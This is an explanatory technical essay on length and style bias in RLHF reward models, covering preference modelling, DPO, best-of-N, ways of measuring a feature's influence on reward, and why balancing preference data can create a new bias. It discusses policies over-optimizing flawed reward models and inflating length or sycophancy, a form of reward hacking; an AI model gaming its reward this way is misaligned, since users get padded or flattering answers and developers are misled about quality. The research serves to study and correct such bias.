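# Reducing a bias's average versus removing a model's dependence on it: length, sycophancy, hedging and formatting

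## How reward models come to favour long answers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on judgements about which of two responses to a prompt is better. Developers use it on a model that has already learned to predict text from a large corpus and to answer questions by imitating examples. The judgements come from people or, increasingly, from other AI models. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats the method as one part of "post-training", alongside the imitation of examples and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. RLHF mostly shapes style, such as tone, layout and how much a model writes. Lambert also lists length bias among its unexpected difficulties. After RLHF, models tend to write longer answers, whether or not the extra words help the reader.

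### From comparisons to a score

The raw material is the preference comparison. An annotator sees a prompt and two responses and marks the better one. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, released 64,832 such comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. A comparison gives an order and no grade, so a statistical model has to turn many of them into scores. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response y to a prompt x a score r(x, y) and assumes that the chance of an annotator choosing y₁ over y₂ is

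P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%.

A reward model is a language model that outputs one such score instead of text. For each comparison, its training loss is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is small when the chosen response scores much higher than the rejected one and large when it scores lower. The loss has no term for quality, so the model can lower it by relying on any property of the text that helps predict the annotators' choices, and length is a very easy one for a network to learn.

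The formula uses only the difference between the scores of responses to the same prompt, so adding a constant to all of those scores doesn't change the predicted probabilities, even if the constant differs from prompt to prompt. A reward model could score every answer about astronomy three points higher than every answer about cooking, and the gap would carry no information.

### From a score to a policy

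The policy is the language model under training, seen as a rule that gives each response a probability for a given prompt. RLHF looks for the policy π that maximizes

average r(x, y) − β · KL(π, π_ref).

Here π_ref is the reference policy, normally the model before this stage of training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the reference, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Stiennon and colleagues say the penalty keeps the outputs varied and also keeps them close to the kind of text on which the reward model was trained. The usual training algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), samples responses, scores them and makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

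This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The best policy is proportional to the reference policy times exp(reward/β). Z(x) makes the probabilities for a prompt add up to one, so it cancels in the ratio between two responses to the same prompt. The odds between them are the reference odds times exp((r₁ − r₂)/β). With β at 0.04, the value in the main length experiments below, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds by about 12. Real training stops short of the optimum, but the formula shows how a small preference for long answers in the reward can become a large one in the policy.

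Rafailov and colleagues state that two rewards give the same preference probabilities and the same optimal policy if they differ only by a function of the prompt. A length bias can therefore do harm only by changing how responses to the same prompt score relative to each other.

The same paper introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which solves the formula for the reward. The result is β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt and can be dropped. The first term is the policy's implicit reward, which measures how much more likely a response is under the policy than under the reference. DPO puts this implicit reward into the Bradley–Terry loss and trains the policy directly on the comparisons, with no separate reward model. Because the comparisons are the same, training still gives the policy an incentive to use whatever predicts them.

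Best-of-N does not train the policy. It draws N responses from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest reward. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that the KL divergence of best-of-N from the reference is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, a formula that earlier papers had taken as exact. For N = 8 the bound is about 1.2. Best-of-N therefore stays fairly close to the reference, but if the reward model scores long answers above equally good short ones, best-of-N will return long answers more often as N grows.

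Either route can optimize against a reward model too far. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and then optimized against the smaller models with PPO or best-of-N. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports that performance grows roughly with the square root of either the KL budget or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Once the number of comparisons is the limiting factor, more optimization can leave performance flat or make it worse.

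### The case of length

Outputs grew longer even in early work. Stiennon and colleagues kept only posts whose human-written summaries ran to between 24 and 48 tokens (words or pieces of words), partly to limit the effect of length on quality, but their policies still learned to write longer summaries. Controlling for length cut annotators' preference for the policies' summaries over the human ones by about 5%, though they still preferred the largest model's summaries about 65% of the time. Later papers also reported longer outputs and mostly dismissed them as an artifact of PPO.

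Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, tested that explanation on three datasets. WebGPT contains 19,600 human comparisons of long-form answers to questions. Stack contains technical questions from StackExchange, with answers ranked by upvotes; the experiments used 100,000 pairs. RLCD contains 40,000 pairs of dialogue responses that a language model wrote under contrasting instructions, such as to be helpful or unhelpful. For each dataset, the researchers trained a reward model, then ran PPO on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model already fine-tuned on examples (the "starting model" below).

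| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer response is the preferred one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of reward with length, eight responses per prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Mean length before and after PPO, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain that remains within length bins | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Win rate over the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
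| Win rate over the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The correlations come from sampling eight responses to each prompt, correlating length with reward among those eight, and averaging over prompts. Because each comparison is within a single prompt, the correlations cannot arise merely because questions that call for long answers also happen to score well. Surprisingly, WebGPT has the mildest length imbalance in its data but the strongest correlation in its reward model, so the reward model must have amplified a weak tendency. It learned little else that predicted preferences, since its accuracy on held-out WebGPT pairs was 61.5%, about six points better than always picking the longer answer.

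To see how much of PPO's reward gain came from length, Singhal and colleagues sorted outputs into bins 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each bin. On WebGPT the total gain was 0.82 and the gain within bins was 0.02. On WebGPT and Stack, the outputs before and after PPO barely overlap in length, which leaves few like-for-like comparisons, so the researchers repeated the analysis with a KL penalty three times as heavy. The within-bin share of the gain was then 15.1% for WebGPT, 56.5% for Stack and 19.1% for RLCD. Stack's high share may make its reward model look less dependent on length than it is, because the starting answers were already close to the maximum length and had little room to grow. The binning also doesn't prove that the extra length was worthless, since a longer answer may well contain more information.

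In one experiment, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula based only on length, 1 − |length/L − 1|, where the target L was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. The judge was AlpacaFarm, a panel of OpenAI models that simulates human annotators. The formula did about as well as the learned reward on all three datasets. The judge itself may favour long answers, so as a partial check they drew eight responses from the starting model and kept the longest. These won only 48% of the time on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, although they were longer than the length-only policy's answers. On Stack they won 57%, so the judge's preference for length could still explain the result there. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discourages repetitive padding and pushes the policy toward fuller description instead. Without the penalty, the length-only win rates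 fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD. Whatever the reason, a higher win rate is poor evidence that a reward model has learned much about quality.

### Attempts to correct it

The next experiments tested four changes to PPO: the heavier KL penalty, rescaling the reward by its running mean and spread, adding a length penalty to the reward, and leaving overlong samples out of the updates. On WebGPT, the runs that trained successfully ended at 120 to 128 tokens, against 230 for standard PPO; on Stack, they ended at 249 or 250, against 257. Every successful run still produced longer answers than the starting model and reached a lower reward than standard PPO, and none beat standard PPO in head-to-head judgements (41% to 49%). The length penalty kept the reward from rising at all on WebGPT and Stack, as did leaving out overlong samples on Stack and RLCD. Although the successful runs gave shorter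 answers than standard PPO, length accounted for much the same proportion of the reward gain as before.

This suggested that the length bias came from the reward model, and therefore from its training data. Singhal and colleagues balanced each dataset by discarding pairs until, for every size of length difference, the longer response was preferred in half of the pairs.

| Standard → balanced data | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
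|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 → −0.13 | 0.55 → −0.09 | 0.67 → 0.62 |
| Reward model accuracy | 61.5% → 52.6% | 70% → 61.9% | 80% → 73.1% |
| Mean length after PPO, in tokens | 230 → none reported | 257 → 148 | 94 → 82 |
| Win rate over standard PPO | none reported | 57% | 44% |

Balancing succeeded only on Stack, where the policy wrote shorter answers than the starting model and the judge preferred them to standard PPO's. On WebGPT, balancing removed the correlation between length and reward, but also nearly all of the reward model's accuracy. On RLCD, it barely changed the correlation, even though length no longer predicted the labels.

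Another change to the data added pairs in which a response to the given prompt is preferred over a response taken from a different prompt. This kept accuracy the same or improved it slightly, and lowered the correlation between reward and length to 0.35 on WebGPT, 0.37 on Stack and 0.43 on RLCD. But the weaker correlation did not reliably make answers shorter. The RLCD policy trained on that reward wrote longer answers than the standard one, 112 tokens compared with 94, and on Stack the length stayed at 256.

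Individual training pairs offer a partial explanation. For most pairs, the reward model's scores for the two responses stayed nearly equal throughout training. Where the scores differed widely, the longer response usually scored higher, including in most of the cases where the model was confidently wrong. Much of the model's learning may therefore come from a small set of easy pairs.

DPO also increased mean length, from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack and from 59 to 68 on RLCD. Reward models do not always favour long answers, however. One trained on judgements of harmlessness had a correlation with length of about −0.3, perhaps because refusals are short. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found that several newer general-purpose reward models penalize verbosity.

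Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, trained a small second model alongside the reward model to absorb the length signal, then discarded it before PPO. The correlation between reward and length fell in all three of their comparisons, in one case from 0.39 to 0.30, but they caution that the method may not eliminate the bias. Later work has not brought the correlation to zero either. In a comparison that included this method, the lowest correlation that *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports for any reward model is 0.468.

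Even a method that reached zero might not remove the length bias. Balanced Stack data came close, at −0.09, but that number is an average over prompts. It would be the same if long answers gained reward on half of the prompts and lost it on the other half, and a policy could gain reward from both effects. This leaves open whether a length bias is fixed once the averages look right, or only once padding or trimming an answer, without changing its substance, no longer changes its score on any kind of prompt.

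## A feature's average, its correlation with reward, and the policy's dependence on it

Length bias can be zero on one measure and large on another. The five measures below run from the easiest to compute to the one most directly relevant to what a policy can exploit. In each, φ(x, y) is the amount of a feature in response y to prompt x. For length, this is the number of tokens.

### Five measures

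The level is the average of φ over a policy's responses to some set of prompts. It describes the policy's output and doesn't involve the reward. A developer whose model averages 230 tokens can append an instruction to answer in about 200, and the average may well fall to 200. But the reward model still scores longer answers higher, so further training against it will push the average back up.

The pooled correlation would reveal this. It is the correlation between φ and reward over responses to many prompts taken together. But it combines the way scores vary among answers to one prompt with the way they vary from prompt to prompt, and these can cancel. Consider two questions with two answers each:

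| | Length in tokens | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Question A, shorter answer | 100 | 1 |
| Question A, longer answer | 200 | 2 |
| Question B, shorter answer | 200 | 0 |
| Question B, longer answer | 300 | 1 |

The correlation between length and reward over all four answers is zero, yet for each prompt the longer answer scores one point more. The within-prompt correlation, computed separately for each prompt and then averaged, is 1.

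The pooled correlation can also change when training doesn't. For example, adding one point to both scores for question B raises the pooled correlation from 0 to 0.71, but has no effect on training because the added point depends only on the prompt. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, remove this artefact by subtracting each prompt's average from both the reward and the features before relating them. They expect this to matter particularly for length, since harder prompts draw longer answers.

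A within-prompt correlation still covers only one feature at a time. Suppose that longer answers to a prompt also tend to contain more hedges (expressions of uncertainty such as "perhaps"), with a correlation of 0.5 between length and hedging. If the reward is length − 2 × hedging, with both features measured in standard deviations from the prompt's average, its covariance with length is 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0. The within-prompt correlation between reward and length is therefore zero, even though padding an answer without adding hedges would raise its reward.

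The linear reliance coefficient separates the two effects. Lamparth and colleagues define it through the best linear fit of the reward on a list of features Φ:

g = (E[ΦΦᵀ])⁻¹ E[Φr].

This is ordinary least-squares regression. The averages E are over an audit set, the fixed collection of responses a developer uses to fit or check a correction. In the example, the regression gives 1 for length and −2 for hedging.

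A straight line can fit the rewards badly, however. The length-only reward that Singhal and colleagues used on WebGPT was 1 − |length/156 − 1|, which peaks at 156 tokens. If the lengths in an audit set are spread evenly on both sides of 156, the coefficient on length (after centring) is zero, even though the reward depends only on length and stretching a 156-token answer to 234 tokens would halve its score. The coefficient also changes with the audit set. It is about +0.0064 per token if every answer is shorter than 156 tokens, and −0.0064 if every answer is longer. In a simulation with a curved reward, Lamparth and colleagues changed the coefficient from 1.0 to −1.4 just by moving the mean of the audit set by one and a half standard deviations.

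Counterfactual dependence avoids the fitted line. It is the change in reward between the two members of a matched pair, r(x, y′) − r(x, y), where y′ has the same substance as y and differs only in the feature. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, give the corresponding ideal a formal definition. Let X(z) be the text that would have existed had the feature Z taken the value z, with all else fixed. Counterfactual invariance to Z means that a predictor f gives the same output for every such version of the text:

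f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′,

except in cases of probability zero. They had in mind tests such as changing "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food" in a restaurant review and checking that the predicted sentiment stays put.

The measured effect of a feature depends on how the feature is changed. Veitch and colleagues give the example of a reviewer whose enthusiasm leads them to write a longer, more detailed review, which is therefore more helpful. A predictor of helpfulness that is fully invariant to enthusiasm would have to ignore the extra detail too. Similarly, asking a model for a longer answer usually adds content, so the change in reward reflects both the extra words and the extra content. A matched pair of answers with the same content but different lengths isolates the effect of the words.

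### When a feature counts as spurious

None of these measures determines whether length ought to affect the reward. Lamparth and colleagues offer a definition that uses only observed data. Let R be the true quality of a response, as opposed to the learned reward. A feature is spurious on an audit set if

E[R | prompt, all the other listed features]

does not depend on it. In other words, once the prompt and the other features are known, the amount of this feature gives no further help in predicting quality.

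Whether a feature counts as relevant or spurious then depends on which other features are listed. If the list contains only length and politeness, length will probably count as relevant, because longer answers tend to contain more correct information and politeness doesn't capture that. Adding the number of correct statements to the list could make length spurious, even though the answers stay the same. Lamparth and colleagues accept this, and expect their definition to count length as relevant in many cases. They treat the causal notion, in which a spurious feature has no direct effect on quality, as the basic one. The observational version matches it only under strong assumptions, including that no unobserved factor influences both the features and quality.

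A matched pair tests the causal notion, which has practical limits too. A three-word answer cannot contain twenty exclamation marks, so some combinations of features have no matched pair. Length is also not always spurious in the causal sense. Padding takes up the reader's time, which may make the answer to a simple factual question worse. The right dependence on such a prompt is then a modest penalty for the extra words, and the test is whether the reward model's penalty is about that size. The rest of the discussion assumes that length is spurious and the right dependence is zero.

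### Two standards

A correction meets the weaker standard if it brings either the feature's mean or its pooled correlation with reward within a chosen tolerance of a target. The target for mean length might be 200 tokens, and the target for the correlation is usually zero.

The stronger standard concerns matched pairs. For every kind of prompt that matters, and for matched pairs (y, y′) across the range of lengths the policy might produce, changing only the feature must leave the score almost unchanged. In the reward, this means that

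|r(x, y′) − r(x, y)| ≤ ε,

where ε is a tolerance small enough to have no practical effect at the intended strength of optimization. In the policy, the same condition applies to the implicit reward:

|β log(π(y′ | x)/π_ref(y′ | x)) − β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x))| ≤ ε.

The ratio to the reference policy is necessary because a language model usually assigns lower probabilities to longer texts, whatever its preferences. Dividing by the reference probability cancels most of that effect and leaves the change that training made.

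At the exact optimum of the RLHF objective, the condition on the reward model and the condition on the policy are identical, since the implicit reward then equals the reward plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In practice they can differ, so evidence about the reward model can't establish whether the policy meets its condition. If training stops early, the policy may acquire only part of the reward model's dependence. Correcting a reward model doesn't change a policy already trained on the uncorrected one, and DPO has no separate reward model to examine. A policy that meets its condition may still favor long answers if the reference policy did, because the condition covers only what training added.

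Meeting the stronger standard doesn't guarantee that a feature's average stays normal, either. Suppose the reward depends only on thoroughness, rising by one point per standard deviation, and thoroughness has a correlation of 0.5 with length. If both features are Gaussian, length has a standard deviation of 50 tokens, and β = 1, the optimal policy's answers grow by 25 tokens on average. They grow because thorough answers tend to be longer, so penalizing the growth would also penalize thoroughness.

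### An average of exactly 200 tokens

A small example shows how much the standards can differ. Half of the prompts are open-ended questions and half are factual ones. On every prompt, the reference policy's answer lengths are Gaussian with mean 200 tokens and standard deviation 50, and β is 1. The reward rises by 0.02 per token for open-ended questions and doesn't depend on length for factual ones. Other properties of the answers vary independently of length.

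With a reward slope of s per token, the optimal policy's distribution of lengths is proportional to

exp(−(length − 200)²/(2 · 2500)) · exp(s · length/β).

Completing the square gives another Gaussian with the same standard deviation and a mean of 200 + 2500s/β. The slope of 0.02 adds 50 tokens to the mean on open-ended questions, and the mean on factual questions stays at 200. The average over all prompts is 225.

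The developer sees an average of 225 and a mean slope of 0.01, and subtracts 0.01 per token from every reward. Lamparth and colleagues treat this kind of correction as the standard case, estimating the reward's linear reliance on a feature and subtracting it. The coefficient is then zero on the audit set, because the estimate came from that set.

| | No penalty | Penalty of 0.01 per token | Same penalty, β = 0.25 |
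|---|---|---|---|
| Reward per token, open-ended questions | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Reward per token, factual questions | 0 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Mean length, open-ended questions | 250 | 225 | 300 |
| Mean length, factual questions | 200 | 175 | 100 |
| Mean length, all prompts | 225 | 200 | 200 |
| Mean slope | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean absolute slope | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Mean squared slope | 0.0002 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

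The average length is back at 200. The mean slope is zero, and so is the pooled correlation on the reference policy's responses. If the rest of the reward varies equally on both kinds of question, the average within-prompt correlation is also zero, so the correction passes every signed test.

Length still affects the reward on every prompt. On an open-ended question, fifty tokens of padding raise the reward by half a point, which multiplies the odds of the padded answer by about 1.65. On a factual question, the same padding lowers the reward by half a point and divides the odds by about 1.65. The penalty halved the reward's dependence on length for open-ended questions but created one for factual questions, where length previously had no effect.

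The last two rows of the table ignore sign. On the absolute measure, the penalty does not reduce dependence but spreads the same amount over twice as many prompts. On the squared measure, it halves the dependence, because the mean of the squares equals the square of the mean plus the variance, here 0.0001 + 0.0001. A uniform penalty can remove the square of the mean, but it shifts all slopes equally and so leaves their variance unchanged. No other uniform per-token penalty would do better.

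Averages must therefore use absolute or squared values instead of signed ones. Absolute values are easier to read because they give the typical change in reward points. Squared values are closer to what optimization can exploit. In the example, the policy gains 2500s²/β in reward on each prompt by changing its response lengths, which averages 0.5 before the penalty and 0.25 after it.

In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) use a squared measure of this kind for policies trained with DPO. In a simplified model where the implicit reward is a weighted sum of features, they square the part of each comparison that comes from spurious features and average the results. They call this average spurious energy, and it is zero only if those features never affect a comparison. A real language model has no such list of weights, so they instead average the squared difference in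 implicit reward within each pair of a held-out set of matched pairs. This requires only the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give to each response.

The squaring has to come before the averaging over prompts. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) groups answers to mathematical problems by length and reports the standard deviation of the groups' mean rewards. For its own reward model, this is only 0.03. The standard deviation ignores sign and would detect a reward that peaks at a middle length. But after the penalty in the 200-token example, gains on open-ended questions and losses on factual ones cancel within every length group, so the group means are equal and the standard deviation is zero.

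Averages in the training data have the same weakness. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) cancels the average difference in style between chosen and rejected responses, but acknowledges that a policy can still learn style where style correlates with factual content.

### Independence and invariance

Testing whether long and short answers have the same distribution of rewards, instead of testing for a correlation, still can't establish that the reward doesn't depend on length. Veitch and colleagues show that an invariant predictor must satisfy independence conditions of this kind, and that which condition applies depends on whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text. They also note that these conditions are necessary but not sufficient, because they concern distributions, while invariance concerns each individual text.

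Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, show that a prediction can be statistically independent of a feature and still change whenever that feature is changed. In one of their examples, adapted here to rewards, a reward model gives each answer a pass or a fail. On half of the prompts the long version passes and the short one fails, and on the other half the reverse happens. Half of the long answers and half of the short ones pass, so the verdict is independent of length, yet rewriting any answer to the other length changes its verdict. The pass rates would be the same if rewriting never changed a verdict, or if it changed 30% of them. Fawkes and Evans prove that no set of independence conditions bounds how often a prediction would stay the same after such a change.

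In *BiasFlow*, Deng, Lin and Yang (2026) trained image classifiers to recognize blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where hair colour is associated with sex. They added a penalty that pulls together the average internal features, or centroids, of men and women within each class. A separate classifier could still identify a person's sex from those features with 72.2% accuracy, down from 92.5%. Deng and colleagues state that groups with equal centroids can still have different distributions, and that the attribute may still be present. The result shows that matching the averages leaves information that a later stage of training could use, but it doesn't prove that the classifier's decisions depend on sex, since a recoverable attribute need not affect them.

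A model's output can also correlate with a feature the model does not use. In *Towards Learning an Unbiased Classifier from Biased Data via Conditional Adversarial Debiasing*, Reimers, Bodesheim and colleagues (2021) consider photographs in which most dogs are light and most cats are dark. A perfect classifier that ignores fur colour will still label light animals as dogs more often than dark ones, because more of them are dogs. For linear models, they prove that the best classifier's output is correlated with the irrelevant feature in such data, and that forcing the correlation to zero reduces accuracy. A reward model that tracked quality perfectly would likewise correlate with length on any audit set where the better answers happen to be longer, so zero is the wrong target for the pooled correlation on such a set.

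Statistical corrections can still reduce a model's dependence on a feature. Veitch and colleagues altered the words "the" and "a" in Amazon clothing reviews so that they carried a signal associated with the star rating, and trained models to predict the rating. When they penalized statistical dependence between the predictions and the signal among reviews with the same rating, the share of predictions that flipped when they reversed the signal fell to 1.4%. In another test on reviews, the causal structure again called for a penalty among reviews with the same label, and penalizing overall dependence instead made the model more sensitive to swapped adjectives. Checking whether a correction has reduced the model's dependence therefore requires testing it on changed texts.

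That test needs a tolerance, as in the two conditions above. Fawkes and Evans also prove that, in almost all causal models with discrete variables, a function is exactly invariant to a feature only if it uses nothing the feature influences. Requiring a difference of exactly zero would therefore rule out nearly every useful reward model.

### The case for controlling only the level

There is a good argument for stopping at the weaker standard, because users see only the answers. If a model's answers were too long and are now about as long as people want, the original complaint is resolved. Average length is also easy to measure. A developer can count tokens in ordinary logs, without access to the reward model or rewriting answers, and the count describes what the policy writes. Matched pairs use edited texts, some of which the policy might never produce, and an edit that accidentally removes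 a useful sentence will look like a dependence on length. Moya and colleagues tested their method in settings where they could fully or partly control the spurious features, and they say that natural preference data will require edits that preserve quality.

Lamparth and colleagues partly support this view, although they mostly criticize how researchers check corrections. They classify the results of a correction by changes in feature averages under the optimized policy, and they admit that this method can miss changes that leave the average the same. They consider the practical risk limited because the main targets of published corrections (length, confidence and sycophancy) are biases in the average amount of a feature. If most real biases push in the same direction on most prompts, correcting the average will also remove most of the dependence.

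Not all real biases behave like that, and how often they do has to be measured. Lamparth and colleagues found that within-prompt correlations persisted after a published length correction had brought the pooled correlation close to zero. When a bias varies between prompts, few users experience the average. In the 200-token example, a typical open-ended answer is 25 tokens too long and a typical factual answer is 25 tokens too short. These errors are small, but they grow in proportion to the difference in slopes, and a factual answer can only get so short before it loses content.

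Developers who use the weaker standard could also report the mean length for each type of question. This takes little effort and would expose the problem here, so it is worth doing. But it works only if the developer's categories match the differences in slope. If the reward had favoured longer answers to beginners and shorter ones to experts, a breakdown into open-ended and factual questions could have shown a mean of 200 tokens for both types.

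The mix of prompts can also change after the audit. If open-ended questions rise from 50% to 80% of prompts, the corrected policy's average rises from 200 to 215 tokens, even though the policy and the reward have not changed. A predictor can fail badly when the shortcut it relies on stops working. Veitch and colleagues trained models to predict whether readers would find a review helpful, using data in which helpfulness and positive sentiment agreed in only 30% of cases. An uncorrected model that had learned this association did worse than chance on test data where the two agreed in 80% of cases.

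Further optimization is the most serious difficulty for a correction used in training. The last column of the table shows the result of keeping the penalty and lowering β to 0.25, which lets the policy move further from the reference. Open-ended answers now average 300 tokens and factual answers 100. The overall average is still 200, so a developer who watched only that number would miss the change. With 80% open-ended questions, the average would be 260, well above the 225 that prompted the correction. A normal average describes one policy on one set of prompts. To predict the effect of the next round of training, a developer needs to know how the reward changes with length on each kind of prompt.

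## Why balanced data can still teach a preference about length

One way to keep length out of a reward is to train on comparisons in which the longer response wins exactly half of the time. Singhal and colleagues tried this by discarding pairs, and it worked on only one of their three datasets. One problem is that a 50:50 split ignores quality. If better answers also tend to be longer, annotators who care only about quality will choose the longer one more than half of the time. Forcing the split to 50:50 can then train a model to penalize length.

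### Mean bias and leakage

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, trace a DPO-trained model's reliance on spurious features, such as length, to two properties of the training comparisons. The first, mean bias, is an average difference in the feature between winning and losing responses. If winners are longer on average, the model starts to favour length from the first update. The second, leakage, comes from a correlation between the feature and real differences in quality. If the better response in a pair also tends to be the longer one, training can make the model rely on length even when winners and losers have the same average length.

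The analysis assumes that changing only a spurious feature would not change any annotator's preference. It also assumes a log-linear policy, which gives each response a probability proportional to exp(θ · φ), where φ lists the response's features and θ holds a weight for each. This simplification makes DPO solvable.

Take two features, quality and length, and let Δφ be the winner's features minus the loser's. The DPO loss for one comparison is −log σ(z), where

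z = β (θ − θ_ref) · Δφ

is the gap in implicit reward and θ_ref holds the reference policy's weights. The loss is lowest where its average gradient is zero:

E[(1 − σ(z)) Δφ] = 0.

When z is small, σ(z) is close to 1/2 + z/4. Substituting this gives

μ/2 − (β/4) Σ (θ − θ_ref) = 0, and therefore θ − θ_ref = (2/β) Σ⁻¹ μ.

The vector μ = E[Δφ] contains the mean differences. The second-moment matrix Σ = E[ΔφΔφᵀ] contains the mean squared difference in each feature on its diagonal and the mean product of the two differences (the cross-moment) off the diagonal. An ordinary reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss follows the same formula, with β = 1 and reference weights of zero.

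Now measure each feature in units of its typical gap within a pair, so that both mean squared differences equal 1, and call the cross-moment c. Leaving out the factor 2/β, the weights are

quality: (μ_quality − c · μ_length) / (1 − c²)

length: (μ_length − c · μ_quality) / (1 − c²).

In the second line, μ_length is the mean bias and −c · μ_quality is the leakage. In the table, the mean quality difference is fixed at 0.5 and the cross-moment at 0.4, while the mean length difference varies.

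| Mean length difference, winner minus loser | Weight on quality | Weight on length | Correlation of reward gap with length gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (balanced) | 0.595 | −0.238 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.4 | 0.405 | 0.238 | 0.73 |

Balanced data produce a preference for shorter answers. In these data, winners and losers have the same average length, even though winners are better by 0.5 on average and better answers tend to be longer, which would normally make winners longer by about 0.2. Among pairs with the same difference in quality, shorter responses must therefore win more often than quality alone would predict, so the fitted model penalizes length. With the factor of 2 restored, an answer one unit longer than an equally good one scores 0.48 lower in implicit reward, which gives it a 38% chance of winning.

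In the last column, the model that ignores length is the one with a correlation of 0.4, so zero correlation is again the wrong target.

These numbers are approximate because they rely on the straight line, which is within 0.02 of σ(z) when z is between −1 and 1 but is off by 0.12 at z = 2. The typical size of z in the balanced example is about 1.1. If the differences between winners and losers are Gaussian, the exact solution makes both weights 42% larger, so their ratio stays the same. In simulations, Moya and colleagues also found that the formula gives spurious weights that are too small once z is large.

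In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues point out that both sources depend only on the distribution the comparisons come from. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind improves the estimates of μ and Σ but doesn't change their true values, so the reliance remains.

### How balancing can create a bias

In the table, the weight on length is zero when the mean length difference is 0.2, which is also the difference unbiased annotators would produce. Suppose they compare 1,000 pairs, and the better response is longer in 700 and shorter in 300. The annotators pick the better response 75% of the time in both groups, so length doesn't influence them.

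| Winning response | All pairs | After balancing |
|---|---|---|
| Better and longer | 525 | 350 |
| Worse and longer | 75 | 50 |
| Better and shorter | 225 | 225 |
| Worse and shorter | 175 | 175 |
| Total | 1,000 | 800 |

The longer response wins 600 of the 1,000 comparisons. If every gap is one unit, the mean differences are 0.5 for quality and 0.2 for length, and the cross-moment is 0.4, as in the middle row of the earlier table. Singhal and colleagues' three datasets had imbalances of roughly this size. Those imbalances could come entirely from quality, but we can't tell from the percentages alone.

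To balance the data, a developer randomly discards 200 of the 600 pairs that the longer response won. Where the better response is longer, it now wins 350 of 525 comparisons, or 67%. Where it is shorter, it wins 225 of 275, or 82%. With only four kinds of pair, DPO can be solved exactly. The solution gives length a weight of −0.41 in the implicit reward, so the longer of two equally good answers has a 40% chance of winning. The annotators had no preference about length, so this preference for shorter answers comes from discarding the pairs.

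Moya and colleagues prove that if either mean bias or leakage is present, the weight on the spurious feature is almost always non-zero. The exception is when the two cancel exactly. In this example, annotators who judge only quality produce that cancellation automatically, and balancing the data destroys it. Moya and colleagues treat the cancellation as a coincidence, which it would be if μ and Σ were arbitrary.

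All of this assumes that the model can tell which response is better. A model that could detect only length would give length a weight equal to its mean difference, again leaving out 2/β. This weight is 0.2 on the original data and zero on the balanced data. Balancing therefore suits a model that cannot judge quality, but overcorrects one that judges it perfectly. Real reward models fall in between, so no single split is right for all of them, and the right split for a given model would change as it got better at judging quality.

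The learned weights also depend on how long training runs. At the start, each feature's weight moves in proportion to that feature's mean difference. On the unbiased annotators' data, the weight on length first rises, then falls back as the weight on quality grows. On balanced data, it starts flat and then turns negative. In a simulation by Moya and colleagues, annotators judged only quality, but the spurious features were correlated with it. The weights on those features overshot the formula's prediction, then drifted down, but were still above it after 15,000 steps. *Style-Debiased DPO*, which cancels the mean difference in style, relies on a limited training budget to keep the policy close to its starting point and offers no guarantee about where longer training would end.

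Experiments confirm that language models pick up spurious features, but these experiments don't separate mean bias from leakage. Moya and colleagues used DPO to train a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to recommend one of two hotels. The correct choice depended on factors such as price, distance and star rating. Seven irrelevant details, including lobby size and the age of the building, correlated with the hotel's quality in the training data. Accuracy was 92% on new pairs where this correlation held, 74% where the details carried no information, and 64% where the correlation was reversed. The labels contained no bias, but the irrelevant details were computed directly from quality, which probably made them easier to use than price and distance.

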